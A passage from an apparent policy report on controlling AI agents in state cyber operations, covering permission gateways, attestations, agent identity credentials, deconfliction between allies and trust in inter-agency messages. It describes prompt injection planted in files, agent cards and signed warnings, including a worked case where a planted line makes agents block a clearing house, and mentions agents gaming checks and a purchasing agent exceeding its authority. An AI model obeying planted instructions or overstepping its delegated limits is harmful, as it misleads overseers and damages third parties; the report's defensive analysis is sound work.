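The third check would be weaker in an operation against a foreign server. AgentBound is designed for cooperative settings, in which a website or company can describe its own system. A ransomware group will not tell a state what depends on its servers, so the state would have to write the contract itself. It would use the same intelligence that produced the target list, so the check would no longer be independent.

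AgentBound has no results yet. Kaul and colleagues define a benchmark that would measure how many forbidden actions get past the checks, and say they will report findings later. They also acknowledge that AgentBound can't stop prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions planted in material it reads, and that its protection is limited by the quality of the rules people write.

### Execution that depends on attested facts

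An attestation is signed evidence from a separate source that a fact holds. Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, builds a system around attestations, on the model of a controlled prescription, which needs a patient record, a check for drug interactions and a valid licence however good the doctor's reasoning is. The agent plans freely but has no power to carry out a high-risk action. If it wanted to shut down server 12, the process would be:

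1. The agent declares its intention to a central hub, which returns a random identifier and a list of facts that somebody must confirm.
2. The agent collects a signed statement of each fact from a different source. Every statement includes the identifier and an expiry time, so the agent can't reuse it for server 13 or save it for the next day.
3. The hub checks that the statements are genuine, current and complete, and applies a fixed rule to the facts.
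4. If the facts satisfy the rule, the hub performs the shutdown or issues a permission for that one action. Otherwise the server stays on.

In the ransomware case, an intelligence analyst might confirm that the group still controls the address, and a deconfliction office might confirm that no other agency is working there. Somebody also has to confirm that the server holds no outsider's data, but only the agent has accessed it. A separate reviewer could inspect the agent's copy before the shutdown, but by then the state would already have the patients' records. A list of file names would expose less but might not give the reviewer enough information. The design therefore protects the clinic's server better than it protects the patients' privacy.

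Salfeld-Nebgen's proof of concept shows that the parts of the system work together, but it does not measure how often the system would prevent harm. Salfeld-Nebgen also acknowledges several limits. A signature proves that a source made a statement, not that the statement is true. A fact can change after the system checks it but before the agent acts. An agent could also split a harmful goal into steps that are each legitimate, as the operators did in the 2025 campaign.

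### Layered permissions in production

The system that Malik and colleagues describe has run for eight months on network infrastructure in hundreds of data centres, with more than 20 AI agents. A request must pass five layers:

| Layer | Example |
|---|---|
| Platform | The user belongs to an approved group |
| Tool | The agent may use the network map but not the device controller |
| Function | It may read a device's details but not change its settings |
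| Parameter | It may not name a production system |
| Context | It may act only during an open incident, on at most ten devices |

The agent can do only what the human behind it is authorized to do, and only when its own role and the current context also allow it. The agents have read-only access to core systems and network devices. An agent that finds a fault hands the repair to a *playbook*, a fixed sequence of steps that engineers have reviewed and tested.

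Over the eight months, the researchers recorded no unauthorised changes, and the system blocked all 47 detected attempts to gain extra privileges. Most refusals came at the parameter layer, so a system that checked only tools and functions would have let many of those requests through. Checks took 3.2 milliseconds on average, so outside controls can keep up with agents, at least for rules that need no human. The system wrongly refused 0.3 percent of legitimate operations. At that rate, a cyber operation with 20,000 legitimate actions would see about 60 mistaken refusals.

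This is the best evidence for any of the three designs, but it is weaker than the headline figure makes it seem. The agents could not write to the most sensitive systems, so a clean record there is unsurprising. "Unauthorised" means contrary to the rules, so the figure excludes harmful actions that the rules allowed. The agents ran on the operator's own network, where engineers knew what each device did, and the researchers were evaluating their own employer's system.

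The playbook is the part most worth copying. In the ransomware case, the agents would gain access, copy the data and report, but none would have permission to shut anything down. A fixed script would shut down the server once an officer had approved it as a target.

The system requires the human behind an agent to have an active session, which suits a long operation badly because nobody stays logged in for 72 hours. AgentBound handles this better. The owner signs a long-lived delegation that does not itself authorize any action, and AgentBound uses it to issue short-lived permissions for each round of work under the rules in force at the time. If officials tightened the rules in hour 30, the next permissions would reflect the change.

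### Checking authority at run time

Burak Oktenli, who researches the governance of autonomous systems, proposed a military version of the gateway in a June 2026 article for West Point's Modern War Institute. He argues that US policy requires human judgement but provides no mechanism for it. If a machine acts by default and finishes before its supervisor can react, he writes, the commander is responsible for the consequences of a decision they never made.

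His mechanism has three parts. A check outside the model decides whether the system may act, so an enemy can't get permission by persuading the model. Before a serious action, the system waits a fixed time for authorisation and aborts if none arrives. How much the system may do alone depends on what the action would affect. It may gather more sensor data without asking, but it needs a human's approval for a strike near protected civilian infrastructure.

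In a second article, published by the Modern War Institute in August, Oktenli adds a rule for restoring permissions. An agent's permissions should shrink as soon as the evidence behind them weakens, and return only after better evidence has persisted. Suppose an agent loses its permission to shut down a server after opening three files of diagnoses, and the next file is a ransom note. If that file immediately restored the permission, criminals could exploit the rule by mixing their files. Under Oktenli's rule, the permission would stay suspended until an officer or a second source had established what the server was for.

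Both articles are opinion pieces by the same author and report no tests. They also rest largely on Directive 3000.09, which exempts cyber capabilities, so the Pentagon would need a separate requirement before the proposal applied to agents used in cyber operations. Oktenli worries that harmless steps can add up to serious harm, but the three parts of his proposal do little to prevent this, since a check tied to the target still covers only one action at a time. The budgets in *Bounded Agents* address the problem more directly.

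### Proving that a human approved

All these designs send some decisions to a human, but this safeguard fails if an agent can give the approval itself. For example, an agent running on an officer's computer might be able to click the approval button while she is logged in.

In 2026, Representative Ronny Jackson of Texas proposed a pilot programme in an amendment before the House Armed Services Committee. It would have let the Pentagon evaluate commercial technology for proving that a human authorised a "consequential action", and which human did so. The programme would have been optional and lasted at most a year, with a report due by March 2028. The amendment does not mention AI agents, but they plainly make the problem it describes worse.

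The pilot was section 231 of the defence bill that the committee reported in June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The committee released the final version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), on 8 December, according to *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (Smith, 2026). The final version's research provisions keep neighbouring pilots on data security and cloud laboratories but not this one, so negotiators seem to have dropped it, unless they moved it to another part of the bill. The Pentagon can probably test such technology anyway, but without the provision it would have no duty to tell Congress what it learned.

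### Judgements that resist rules

Critics can say that this approach enforces the easy limits and leaves out the important ones. A gateway cannot look up whether an attack is proportionate or whether an action is necessary. Under the law of armed conflict, an attack is disproportionate if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Necessity depends on whether the action is needed at all, or whether something milder would do.

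Even identifying a server as a clinic's requires judgement. Ransomware groups steal medical records so they can threaten to publish them. A file of diagnoses on a criminal server may be a stolen copy, in which case shutting down the server wouldn't interrupt anyone's treatment. But a file that looks identical could be a clinic's working database, on a machine that the clinic rents from the same host or that the group has taken over.

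Defenders of formal rules reply that the software only has to detect when a person should make the judgement. It can follow a rule that says "if files contain diagnoses, suspend the shutdown and alert an officer" without assessing proportionality, and the officer can telephone the clinic. People can also do much of the legal work beforehand. The Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, written about drones, proposes that commanders decide in advance how much autonomy a certified system may have in each area, based on the risk there, and grant it for a limited time. A cyber version might let agents act more freely on servers that only the group uses, and require approval for every step at a hosting company whose customers include hospitals.

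The reply is good enough for the clinic as long as somebody recognises the records, because waiting costs little there. It fails in other circumstances:

- *Nothing triggers the stop.* The records may be encrypted, in an unfamiliar format or in a language the detector handles badly. Criminals can also plant a note that describes real records as test data. The shutdown then proceeds as normal, and no officer knows there was a question.
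- *The trigger fires too often.* If 15 of the 40 servers hold stolen medical files, the officer gets 15 alerts, and 14 may be harmless. She may start approving them at a glance, or her superiors may loosen the rule.
- *The harm is somewhere else.* A server with no medical data might pass messages between a clinic and its laboratory. Nothing on the machine would reveal that patients depended on it.
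- *Stopping does damage.* A defensive agent that pauses while malware spreads through a hospital network has also made a choice about patients. For such cases officials have to decide in advance which error they prefer.

Better detectors would help with the first two problems. The third needs better intelligence before the operation starts, and the fourth needs an official willing to put in writing that the agent should sometimes act without waiting for anyone.

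## Proving which agent is acting and for whom

A gateway that lets only one agent copy from server 12 must identify which agent sent each request. Inside a single organisation, this mostly requires careful record-keeping. It becomes much harder when the agent contacts another organisation, whose staff did not build it and cannot inspect the machine it runs on.

"Agent identity" covers four separate facts:

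| Fact | Question | Example from the ransomware case | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance | Which running copy is this? | The twelfth of the 50 agents | A secret key that no other copy holds |
| Software | Which model and program does it run? | The version the agency tested | An attestation from the machine |
| Principal | On whose behalf does it act? | The officer who started it, and her agency | A signed token from the agency |
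| Permissions | What may it do? | Copy from server 12 until noon | The same token, or a record at the gateway |

An agent proves these facts with *credentials*, which are cryptographically signed items that it presents to whoever is checking.

Each fact can change while the others stay the same. All 50 agents run the same software for the same principal, but they are 50 instances with different permissions. Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* points out that an agent may act for several principals within one task, which could easily happen in an operation that two allies run together. In a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask whether an agent's identity data should be fixed or last only as long as a task.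 The answer seems to depend on which fact the data records. The principal may stay the same for months, but an instance exists only while it runs, and its permissions may change every hour.

### When one fact stands in for another

Identity checks often fail because somebody verifies one of the four facts and assumes the rest. The simplest example is an agent that uses a person's login, which NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, describes as a common way to give agents access to data and services. The receiving system then records that an officer opened a file even if her agent opened it. She can't prove that the agent did it, and she can also blame the agent for files she opened herself. The agent also gets all of her access, including whatever she needs for unrelated duties.

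A *service account* is a login that belongs to a program instead of a person. *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account* (Bradshaw, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a team in a hurry gives a purchasing agent an existing service account with broad permissions. Two weeks later, auditors find orders that exceed the agent's delegated authority and contracts awarded without competition. The agent has also changed suppliers' bank details during a data "fix", and the finance system approved the changes automatically because the account had the necessary permissions. The system treated those permissions as proof that somebody responsible had approved the changes, but the agent had no named sponsor. If several programs had shared the account, the auditors might not have known which of them placed the orders.

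Identifying an agent's software also does little to identify its principal. The attackers in Taiwan used OpenClaw, which anyone can download, so a victim who verified that an agent was running a genuine copy would still know almost nothing about who sent it.

Many systems check none of the four facts, only whether the agent holds the right piece of text. Anyone who presents a *bearer token* gets access, just as anyone who presents a cloakroom ticket gets the coat. NIST warns that people often leave these tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs.

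Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026 and had more than 1.5 million agent accounts within days. Csernatoni and Pawlak report that a misconfigured database exposed 1.5 million authentication tokens, tens of thousands of email addresses, and private messages between agents. If the tokens were ordinary bearer tokens, anyone who found one could have acted as the agent it belonged to. Only 17,000 people operated the accounts, about 88 each, so an observer could not assume that each account represented a different person.

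Moltbook was an experiment with careless security, so it is weak evidence of how often governments make the same mistake. It is better evidence of how easily agents can make one source look like many. If 50 of a state's agents each tell an ally that a server belongs to criminals, the ally has heard from one source, but it can discover this only if the agents' credentials name the principal they act for.

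The network system that Malik and colleagues built at Microsoft uses what they call a compound identity to record the agent and the person it acts for separately. Each operation carries a token from the human who delegated the work, the agent's identity, and context such as the incident that prompted it. The system confirms that the human's token is fresh and the agent's identity is valid before it considers any permission, and every log entry links the action to both the human and the agent. The agent's identity seems to belong to the service as a whole rather than to each running copy, so investigators might need other records to find which copy acted. The design also depends on one company controlling both ends of every request.

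### One request, from key creation to revocation

Suppose the agent working on server 12 needs to find out who rents the server, because the renter might be a clinic. The server is in an allied country, whose national cyber centre keeps a record of hosting customers. The agent can identify itself openly to an ally, and the exchange could go as follows.

When the agent starts, software on its machine creates two linked numbers: a private key, which stays there, and a public key, which anyone may see. The software signs the agent's messages with the private key, and recipients use the public key to check the signatures. The private key belongs in a security chip or in the software around the model, never in text that the model reads, so that an attacker can't trick the model into revealing it.

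A signature shows that the holder of a certain key sent a message, but not who the holder is. A *public-key certificate* identifies the holder. It is a statement, signed by a trusted body called a certificate authority, that a public key belongs to a named holder until a certain time. Websites use these certificates to prove their identity to browsers.

SPIFFE, a framework for giving identities to running programs, can automate the work. Its companion software, SPIRE, checks which program is running and on which machine, then issues the certificate. In this example, the certificate lasts an hour, and the agent collects a new one before it expires. SPIFFE uses whatever names an administrator registers. If she registers all 50 agents as one entry, their certificates will all carry the same name and won't identify the individual instance.

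Software is the hardest of the four facts to prove to an outsider. SPIRE can check the program on the agent's own machine, but not a model that the program queries on a supplier's servers. Only the supplier could attest to that model. Anthropic's short-lived policy of silently limiting Fable 5 for some work suggests that a customer may not know exactly what it is running, and an ally would know even less.

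The agent still has to prove its principal and its permissions. For this it can use OAuth, a widely used standard for giving a program limited access without handing over a password. In an OAuth *token exchange*, the agent sends its agency's authorisation server two things: evidence that an officer approved the work, and proof of its own identity. The server returns a new token. The standard allows two versions of this. With impersonation, the recipient sees only the officer, which recreates the problem of the borrowed login. With delegation, the token names both the officer and the agent. A delegation token for this request might contain:

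- the principal: officer 4471 of the agency;
- the agent acting for her: agent 12;
- the only recipient who may accept it: the ally's cyber centre;
- the permission: read the hosting record for server 12;
- the expiry time: five minutes after issue;
- the agent's public key, so that nobody else can use the token.

The permission can be no wider than what the agent already holds.

The ally's centre can check these credentials only if the two agencies have already exchanged their certificate authorities' public keys. It first confirms that the agency's authority signed the certificate and that the certificate has not expired. It then sends the agent a random number to sign, and a valid signature proves that the agent holds the private key. Next it checks the token's signature, recipient and expiry time, and confirms that the key in the token matches the one in the certificate. Finally it checks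 its own rules on what this partner may see. If every check passes, the centre sends the record and logs both names. Unlike a bearer token, this token would be useless to a thief who had copied nothing else, because the thief could not sign the random number.

*Revocation* means cancelling a credential before it expires. Suppose in hour 30 the agency discovers that agent 12 is following instructions planted in a file. The agency can immediately refuse to issue new tokens and stop renewing the agent's certificate. But a token already issued will work for up to five more minutes, unless the ally checks a list of revoked credentials. A service that accepts the certificate alone might admit the agent for up to an hour.

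In five minutes, an agent making three requests per second, a plausible rate given the peak of the 2025 espionage campaign, can make 900 requests. The ally can close this gap by checking a revocation list at every request, but it then has to decide what to do when it can't reach the list. Refusing the agent is safer, but it lets anyone who can take the list offline halt the work. Revocation also can't take back a hosting record that the agent has already received.

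### Verifiable credentials and registries

In the example above, the agent could get a token only while its agency's server was online. A *verifiable credential* works more like a passport. The issuer signs it once, the holder keeps it, and anyone who has the issuer's public key can check the signature without contacting the issuer. Designers often combine it with a *decentralised identifier*, a name that its owner can prove they control by using a private key.

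Kroehl (2026), in *Trust Without Trusting*, describes a commercial system of this kind. A sample credential lets a shopping agent place orders but keeps it out of the shop's administration pages. It names the issuer and the holder, limits the agent to 20 requests an hour between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m., and gives an address for checking revocation. It is valid for three months, far longer than the hour in the example above, so its safety depends mostly on the revocation check. The system rightly refuses an agent if it can't reach the revocation service. But Kroehl, whose company sells the system, acknowledges that one organisation runs its registry. A verifier therefore still needs a central party to learn whether a credential is still valid, although it can check the signature without one.

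A live revocation check has another drawback for an intelligence service, because whoever runs the revocation service can learn which agency is checking which agent, and when. Agencies can avoid this by regularly downloading the whole revocation list, if they accept that it will be slightly out of date.

A registry helps organisations find each other's agents. Huang, Narajala and colleagues proposed the Agent Name Service in 2025, modelling it on the system that turns website names into network addresses. An agent's name includes its function, provider and version, and a lookup returns its address and certificate. A national cyber centre could register the agent that receives malware reports so that foreign partners can find it. The registry can confirm which organisation provides the agent, but not whom the agent is acting for in a particular request or what that principal has allowed it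 to do.

Two other proposals cover more of the four facts. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes giving each instance an ID, even for a single chat session, and attaching information such as safety certifications and past incidents. This would work poorly for agents that exist for 72 hours, because they have no history. The incidents would have to be attached to the software or the principal instead, and few states would publish the failures of their cyber agents. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) proposes three linked tokens: one identifies the human, one identifies the agent, and a delegation token records what the human has allowed that agent to do. This is close to the token exchange above, but the approval is a separate item that an investigator can inspect. The recipient cannot tell from any of these designs whether an agent deserves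 its trust.

### Where the standards stand in late 2026

Most of the parts used in the example are finished standards, including public-key certificates, OAuth 2.0 and its token exchange, but there is no agreed way to combine them for agents that delegate work across several organisations. *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper, similarly describes today's frameworks as adequate for simple agents and delegated authority in highly autonomous systems as an open problem.

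In the United States, NIST is doing most of the public work on agent identity. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026, according to the identity consultancy IDMWORKS. The initiative aims to support industry-led standards, encourage open-source protocols, and advance research on agent authentication and identity.

The concept paper by Booth and colleagues had opened for comment twelve days earlier. The work was so early that the paper's questions included what counts as strong authentication for an agent, how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, and how to tie the agent's identity to a human's approval. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the outline of a November conference talk, that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses.

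NIST has since published several smaller pieces. On 15 September NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens. Jadhav (2026), in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*, reports that they cover how agencies and cloud providers should issue, verify and revoke tokens. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), the second post in the series that began in August, followed on 27 October. The project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, summarises the comments and still invites more. (It now uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the concept paper used "AI".) NIST plans to eventually publish a practice guide based on systems built in its laboratory.

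The concept paper also concentrates on agents inside an enterprise and leaves external agents from untrusted sources for possible later work. This is a sensible start, because an enterprise can see both the agent and the systems it uses. But the paper provides only part of what two governments need when their agents exchange requests.

Industry has moved a little faster. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) reached version 1.0 in March. The internet-standards drafts most relevant to agents are still unfinished, and NIST described these three in August as emerging or in development:

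- Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) would carry a program's identity from one system to another.
- The Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant would let one service rely on another's statement about who a user is.
- Transaction Tokens would carry the original authorisation through a chain of humans and agents, and help narrow it at each step.

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops standards for proving which agent is acting and for whom, lets a draft lapse after six months unless somebody renews it. An agency that builds a system on a current draft should expect to rework it later.

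Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, published the first version of its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* on 22 January 2026. The framework suggests that organisations use robust identity management and access controls so that they can trace and control what agents do. Kroehl overstates this by writing that it requires every agent to carry a verifiable digital identity. Compliance is voluntary, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains, although organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. That liability gives companies a good reason to keep records, but it gives much less reason to an agency whose operations are secret and whose victims may never learn whom to sue.

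The most direct evidence about states comes from Doug Cossa, the chief information officer of the US intelligence community. In PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026), he acknowledges that US government agencies have no unified system for establishing an agent's identity. Cossa wants every agent to have the equivalent of a birth certificate and, as of August, planned to start pilots in the autumn. He had a reason to stress the gap because he was promoting his own office's project, but an official is unlikely to invent such a weakness.

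### Recognisable to allies but not to the target

In the cases so far, the agent is meant to show the recipient who sent it. A covert agent has to hide this from its target, but its own side still needs all four facts. An agent running on the state's own machines can prove its identity to the state's gateway without sending any credential to the target. An agent running inside the target's network has to carry its key, so the state must assume that the target may find the key.

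Allies are a harder problem. Suppose an ally's intelligence service is already inside server 7, secretly reading the ransomware group's messages. If the state shuts down the server, the ally loses its source. Even services of the same country can collide like this. In 2016 the security firm CrowdStrike found two Russian intelligence groups in the US Democratic National Committee's network. They were stealing the same passwords, and neither seemed to know about the other.

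Allies could avoid some collisions with a shared deconfliction register, in which each agency enters the systems it is working on and checks for matches before it acts. However, a leak would expose every agency's operations at once. Storing scrambled versions of the addresses would give little protection. There are only about 4.3 billion addresses of the older, still common type (IPv4), so a computer that can scramble a billion per second could test them all in under five seconds and uncover every entry. A better method is *private set intersection*, a cryptographic technique that shows two agencies which entries their lists have in common and nothing else. A match would still reveal that the ally is working on that system, and a dishonest partner could submit a huge list to see what matches. The agencies would need to limit the length of lists and log every check.

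A register also goes out of date, because agents choose their routes as they go and allies start new operations. In the ransomware case, the state could check again just before each shutdown, which would add only 40 queries. Checking every machine along the way would be much harder, and an agent with no outside connection couldn't check at all.

Operators who discover that their operations conflict still have to decide which one gives way. The Washington Post reported in 2010 that the US military had dismantled an online forum that the CIA and Saudi Arabia were using to watch extremists. The CIA knew of the plan and objected, but the military considered the forum a danger to American troops in Iraq. The operation also disrupted more than 300 servers in Saudi Arabia, Germany and Texas. A president can settle such a dispute within one government, but allied states have no common superior, so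 they need to agree on a rule beforehand, for example that whoever is already on a server can delay a shutdown by 48 hours.

The second method is a secret recognition signal, like the coded radio replies that military aircraft use to tell friends from enemies. An ally that found the agent could recognise it without a central list. But any mark that allies can recognise may also help the target. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked tools that researchers attribute to the US National Security Agency. The CrySyS Lab in Budapest found that some of the tools searched a computer for traces of about 45 other hacking operations, and in some cases warned the operator that a tool was friendly. After the leak, any target could look for the same traces.

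A signal that changes every time and only holders of a secret key can recognise would be safer. But each ally given the key adds to the risk of a leak, and an adversary who obtained it might imitate the signal so that allied defenders would leave the adversary's agents alone. Recognition also comes late, because the two agents must already be on the same machine.

The third method is to tell the ally afterwards. This avoids the risk of a list or signal leaking beforehand, but by then the ally has already lost its source on server 7. Telling the ally can still help it repair the damage and stop it from attributing the attack to someone else.

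An ally may reasonably doubt an account that the state wrote after an operation went wrong. The state could instead record the targets, agents and mandate beforehand, add a long random number so that nobody can guess the contents from a fingerprint, and give the ally a cryptographic fingerprint of the record. When the state later discloses the record, the ally can check that nobody has altered it. The state might still keep embarrassing records sealed, but if it numbered all its records in sequence, the ally would at least know how many it had withheld.

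For the ransomware operation, the best choice is probably to share a register with a few close allies, check it before each shutdown, and tell the other allies afterwards. The shutdowns are few, and they are the actions most likely to make an ally lose its access. A recognition signal adds too little to justify the risk of a leak. No agency was running an operation against the clinic, so its server would produce no match and none of the three methods would help it.

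## Trust and communication between agents of different organisations

Suppose the ally's cyber centre has verified all four identity facts about agent 12. The agent then reports that server 12 belongs to criminals and asks the centre to have the hosting company disconnect it. The identity checks are not evidence that the report is true.

*Trust* is justified reliance on an agent for a particular task. The centre relies on the agent if it acts on the agent's report and would suffer if the report were wrong. Its reliance is justified if it has evidence that the agent does this kind of work well. Trust is limited to a particular task because such evidence seldom carries over to other work. For example, the centre may have good reason to trust agent 12 to copy an address correctly but no reason to trust its opinion about who rents the machine.

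An agent with valid credentials can still be wrong, as Claude was in 2025 when it reported passwords that did not work. An attacker can compromise an agent by planting instructions in a file it reads, and the agent will go on signing messages with its genuine key. An agent can also cheat by passing the checks on its work without doing the work. Independent confirmation is the best remedy for honest errors. Limiting what an agent's messages can trigger helps more when the agent is compromised, and using checks it can't see in advance helps more when it cheats.

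Trust doesn't always require knowing an agent's identity, either. If an anonymous agent sends the centre malware, analysts can take the file apart to see what it does.

### Four grounds for trust

| Ground | What it shows | How someone can game it |
|---|---|---|
| Institutional vouching | A body with a reputation to lose stands behind the agent | Vouch without looking, or for political reasons |
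| Attested software | The agent runs a known program | Give the genuine program false data or bad instructions |
| Test results | The agent did well on certain tasks on a certain day | Train it for the test, or deploy a different version afterwards |
| Track record | The agent has done well in real work | Fake the reviews, or build a good record on easy jobs and then exploit it |

On 1 May 2026 CISA (2026), the US civilian cyber defence agency, joined the National Security Agency and the allied cyber centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom in releasing guidance on adopting AI agents. Vouching for another state's agent would be much harder than jointly endorsing a set of practices, as these agencies did, because an agency would be risking its reputation on software it may never have inspected.

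An agent can pass a test despite reasoning badly. *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives a constructed example in which two models calculate a stroke-risk score for a 58-year-old man, and both reach the correct answer of 2. One model applies the eight scoring rules in turn. The other skips a rule, confuses the man's age with his weight and a blood value, and infers his high blood pressure from a kidney measurement although the notes state it. A test that checks only the answer would pass both models, but the second could miss high blood pressure in a patient with healthy kidneys. Similarly, an agent that identifies criminal servers could score well by relying on location if all the criminal servers in the test were in one country.

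A track record seems harder to fake, but the best public evidence on track records is discouraging. ERC-8004 is an open registry, running on several blockchains since early 2026, in which anyone can register an agent and almost anyone can rate it. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every registration and rating on three of these blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They found more than 170,000 registered agents, but only 3 to 15 percent, depending on the blockchain, had a valid registration file and at least one working address. They also looked for Sybils (many accounts controlled by one party) by tracing which reviewers received their first funds from the same source.

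| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no valid rating left after removing them | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of moving an agent's score past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

A shared source of funds is a strong sign of coordination rather than proof, so the true shares may be lower. The cost figures don't depend on that method. They are so low partly because a simple average gives every rating unlimited influence. If an agent has *n* ratings with mean *m*, a single new rating *v* moves the mean to any target *t*:

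*v = (n + 1)t − nm*

The most-rated agent in the registry had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9. A single rating of about −155,000, which the registry would accept, would bring that mean down to zero. If the score were the median instead, an attacker would have to control about half of the ratings to manipulate it this way. On each blockchain, at least 98.7 percent of ratings came without any evidence that the reviewer had ever dealt with the agent.

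Fake participants are less of a problem between states than in an open market, because an attacker cannot create large numbers of fake allied governments. However, a hostile service that controlled an agent could let it send accurate warnings for a year so that partners would believe an important false one later. A good record on routine warnings is therefore a poor reason to accept a shutdown request. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends tying evidence of an agent's past behaviour to its operator, software version and permitted tasks. This would at least stop an operator from replacing the model and keeping the old model's reputation.

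### How the agents exchange messages

The two open standards that matter most here are the Model Context Protocol (MCP) and Agent2Agent (A2A). MCP, which Anthropic introduced, connects an agent to tools and data, such as a database of known malware. A2A, which Google released in April 2025, lets one agent hand a task to another. The Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, now oversees both.

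According to *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers (Ghumare, 2026), A2A standardises four things. An *agent card* is a public file that describes what an agent does, where to reach it and how to log in. A *message* carries text, files or structured data. A *task* is a piece of work with a number and a status, such as working, completed or waiting for input. An *artifact* is the result of a task. To ask a partner's agent to analyse a file, an agent would fetch the partner agent's card, send a message, follow the task and collect the artifact.

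A2A treats the other agent as opaque, so the requester doesn't learn its model, tools, memory or plan. Intelligence agencies would insist on this secrecy anyway. But the secrecy means the exchange gives the requester almost no reason to trust the other agent, so the grounds for trust have to come from elsewhere.

MCP is more widely used. The NSA's security guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), describes it as the de facto standard for communication between AI services. In the version that the Model Context Protocol (2026) project released on 28 July, each request is self-contained and does not rely on an earlier handshake. The request names the tool in a header, so a gateway can permit or refuse it without reading the body. A carefully designed gateway would still check that the body asks for the same tool.

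Neither standard makes an exchange safe by itself. TechInformed's *NSA warns enterprises over security gaps in AI agent protocol* reports that MCP, according to its own specification, cannot enforce consent, privacy or tool safety, so whoever builds the software at each end must do so. The NSA lists poor access controls, poor approval procedures and limited audit logs among the common weaknesses.

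### What a signature leaves open

Encryption prevents outsiders from reading or altering a message in transit, and usually confirms which server is at the other end of the connection. That protection ends when the message arrives, but a signature stays with the message or card. AG2's *Card Signing*, a page of developer documentation, explains that the signature still works after somebody has stored the card or passed it through a registry. Signing protects against an attacker who copies a trusted agent's card and changes only the address, so that other agents send their work to the attacker.

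Ghumare stresses that even when a signature is valid, the recipient still has to decide whether it wants to deal with the organisation behind the key. Text that contains a prompt injection can also carry a valid signature.

A language model receives its instructions and the material it is working on as one stream of text, and can mistake one for the other. If an honest agent quotes an attacker's file in a signed report, its signature also covers the attacker's words. The next agent correctly verifies the signature, then reads a planted instruction that has arrived from a trusted partner. Attackers can also hide instructions in an agent card's description or examples, which the client's model reads before any work begins.

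Partners can reduce the risk of prompt injection by agreeing to exchange fixed fields, such as an address, a time and a level of confidence, and keeping free text to a minimum. The recipient can also have a model without tools read the free text, so that a successful injection can produce a bad summary but cannot trigger an action. Neither precaution removes the risk entirely, since a bad summary can still mislead whoever acts on it.

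### One warning, three agents

*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) describes defensive agents that trace a single alert to related users, machines and network traffic, and fetch logs when something looks serious. Suppose a bank's agent notices a payroll computer sending data to an unfamiliar address, finds malware on the machine, and writes a warning. The warning contains the address, the time, and the malware's fingerprint and a few lines of its text.

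The attacker expected an AI system to read those lines. In one of them, the attacker claims that a second address belongs to the same attack and that defenders should block it too. The second address belongs to a clearing house that settles payments between banks.

| Step | Checked | Not checked |
|---|---|---|
| The bank's agent writes the warning | The computer contacted the first address, and the fingerprint matches the malware | Whether criminals control that address or share it with other customers |
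| The bank sends the warning to its national cyber agency | The bank's credentials, its permission to file reports, and the signature | Whether the warning is true, and whether it contains planted instructions |
| The agency's agent writes its own version | Whether the agency has other reports about the first address | Whether anyone saw traffic to the second address |
| The agency sends its version to an ally | The agency's credentials and signature, and the rules on sharing | The bank's original, which the ally never sees |
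| The ally's agent blocks both addresses | Whether its permissions cover blocking | Whether the evidence justifies blocking the second address |

Every signature in this chain is valid, yet the ally has cut itself off from a clearing house. The mistake starts at the agency, whose agent treats the planted line as the bank's finding. A simple rule at either government would have caught it by allowing an address to be blocked only if the warning includes a log record of contact with that address. Applying this rule requires no judgement by a model.

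The ally can't verify the bank's signature because the agency had to remove the bank's name and its customers' data, and any edit invalidates the signature. The ally therefore has to trust the agency. The agency could attach a cryptographic fingerprint of the original so that investigators could compare the two versions later.

Stated confidence also tends to rise as information passes between organisations. The bank might write "possibly criminal", the agency might change this to "probably criminal", and the ally's agent might then add the address to a list of confirmed threats, although nobody has added any evidence. Partners can prevent this by requiring a reason whenever someone raises the confidence level.

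The ally may also receive the agency's warning again through a third country and mistake it for independent confirmation. If two independent sources are each wrong 5 percent of the time, the chance that both are wrong is one in 400 (0.05 × 0.05). If the third country only repeated the agency's warning, the chance is still one in 20. Each warning should therefore carry a code for its original source, which need not reveal who the source is. This matters more with A2A because its notification system may deliver the same notice twice.

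Suppose the ally now asks for the full log. The agency's agent can't release it without the bank's consent, so it pauses the task and passes the request back. A2A has a status for tasks paused this way, but Ghumare notes that the status alone grants no permission. Any password or token should travel by a separate route, since every agent in the chain can read the messages it passes on. The specification also requires a server to give the same response whether a task doesn't exist or the requester isn't allowed to see it. Otherwise, an ally could try task numbers one after another to find out which investigations the agency has open.

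### A trust calculation that others can repeat

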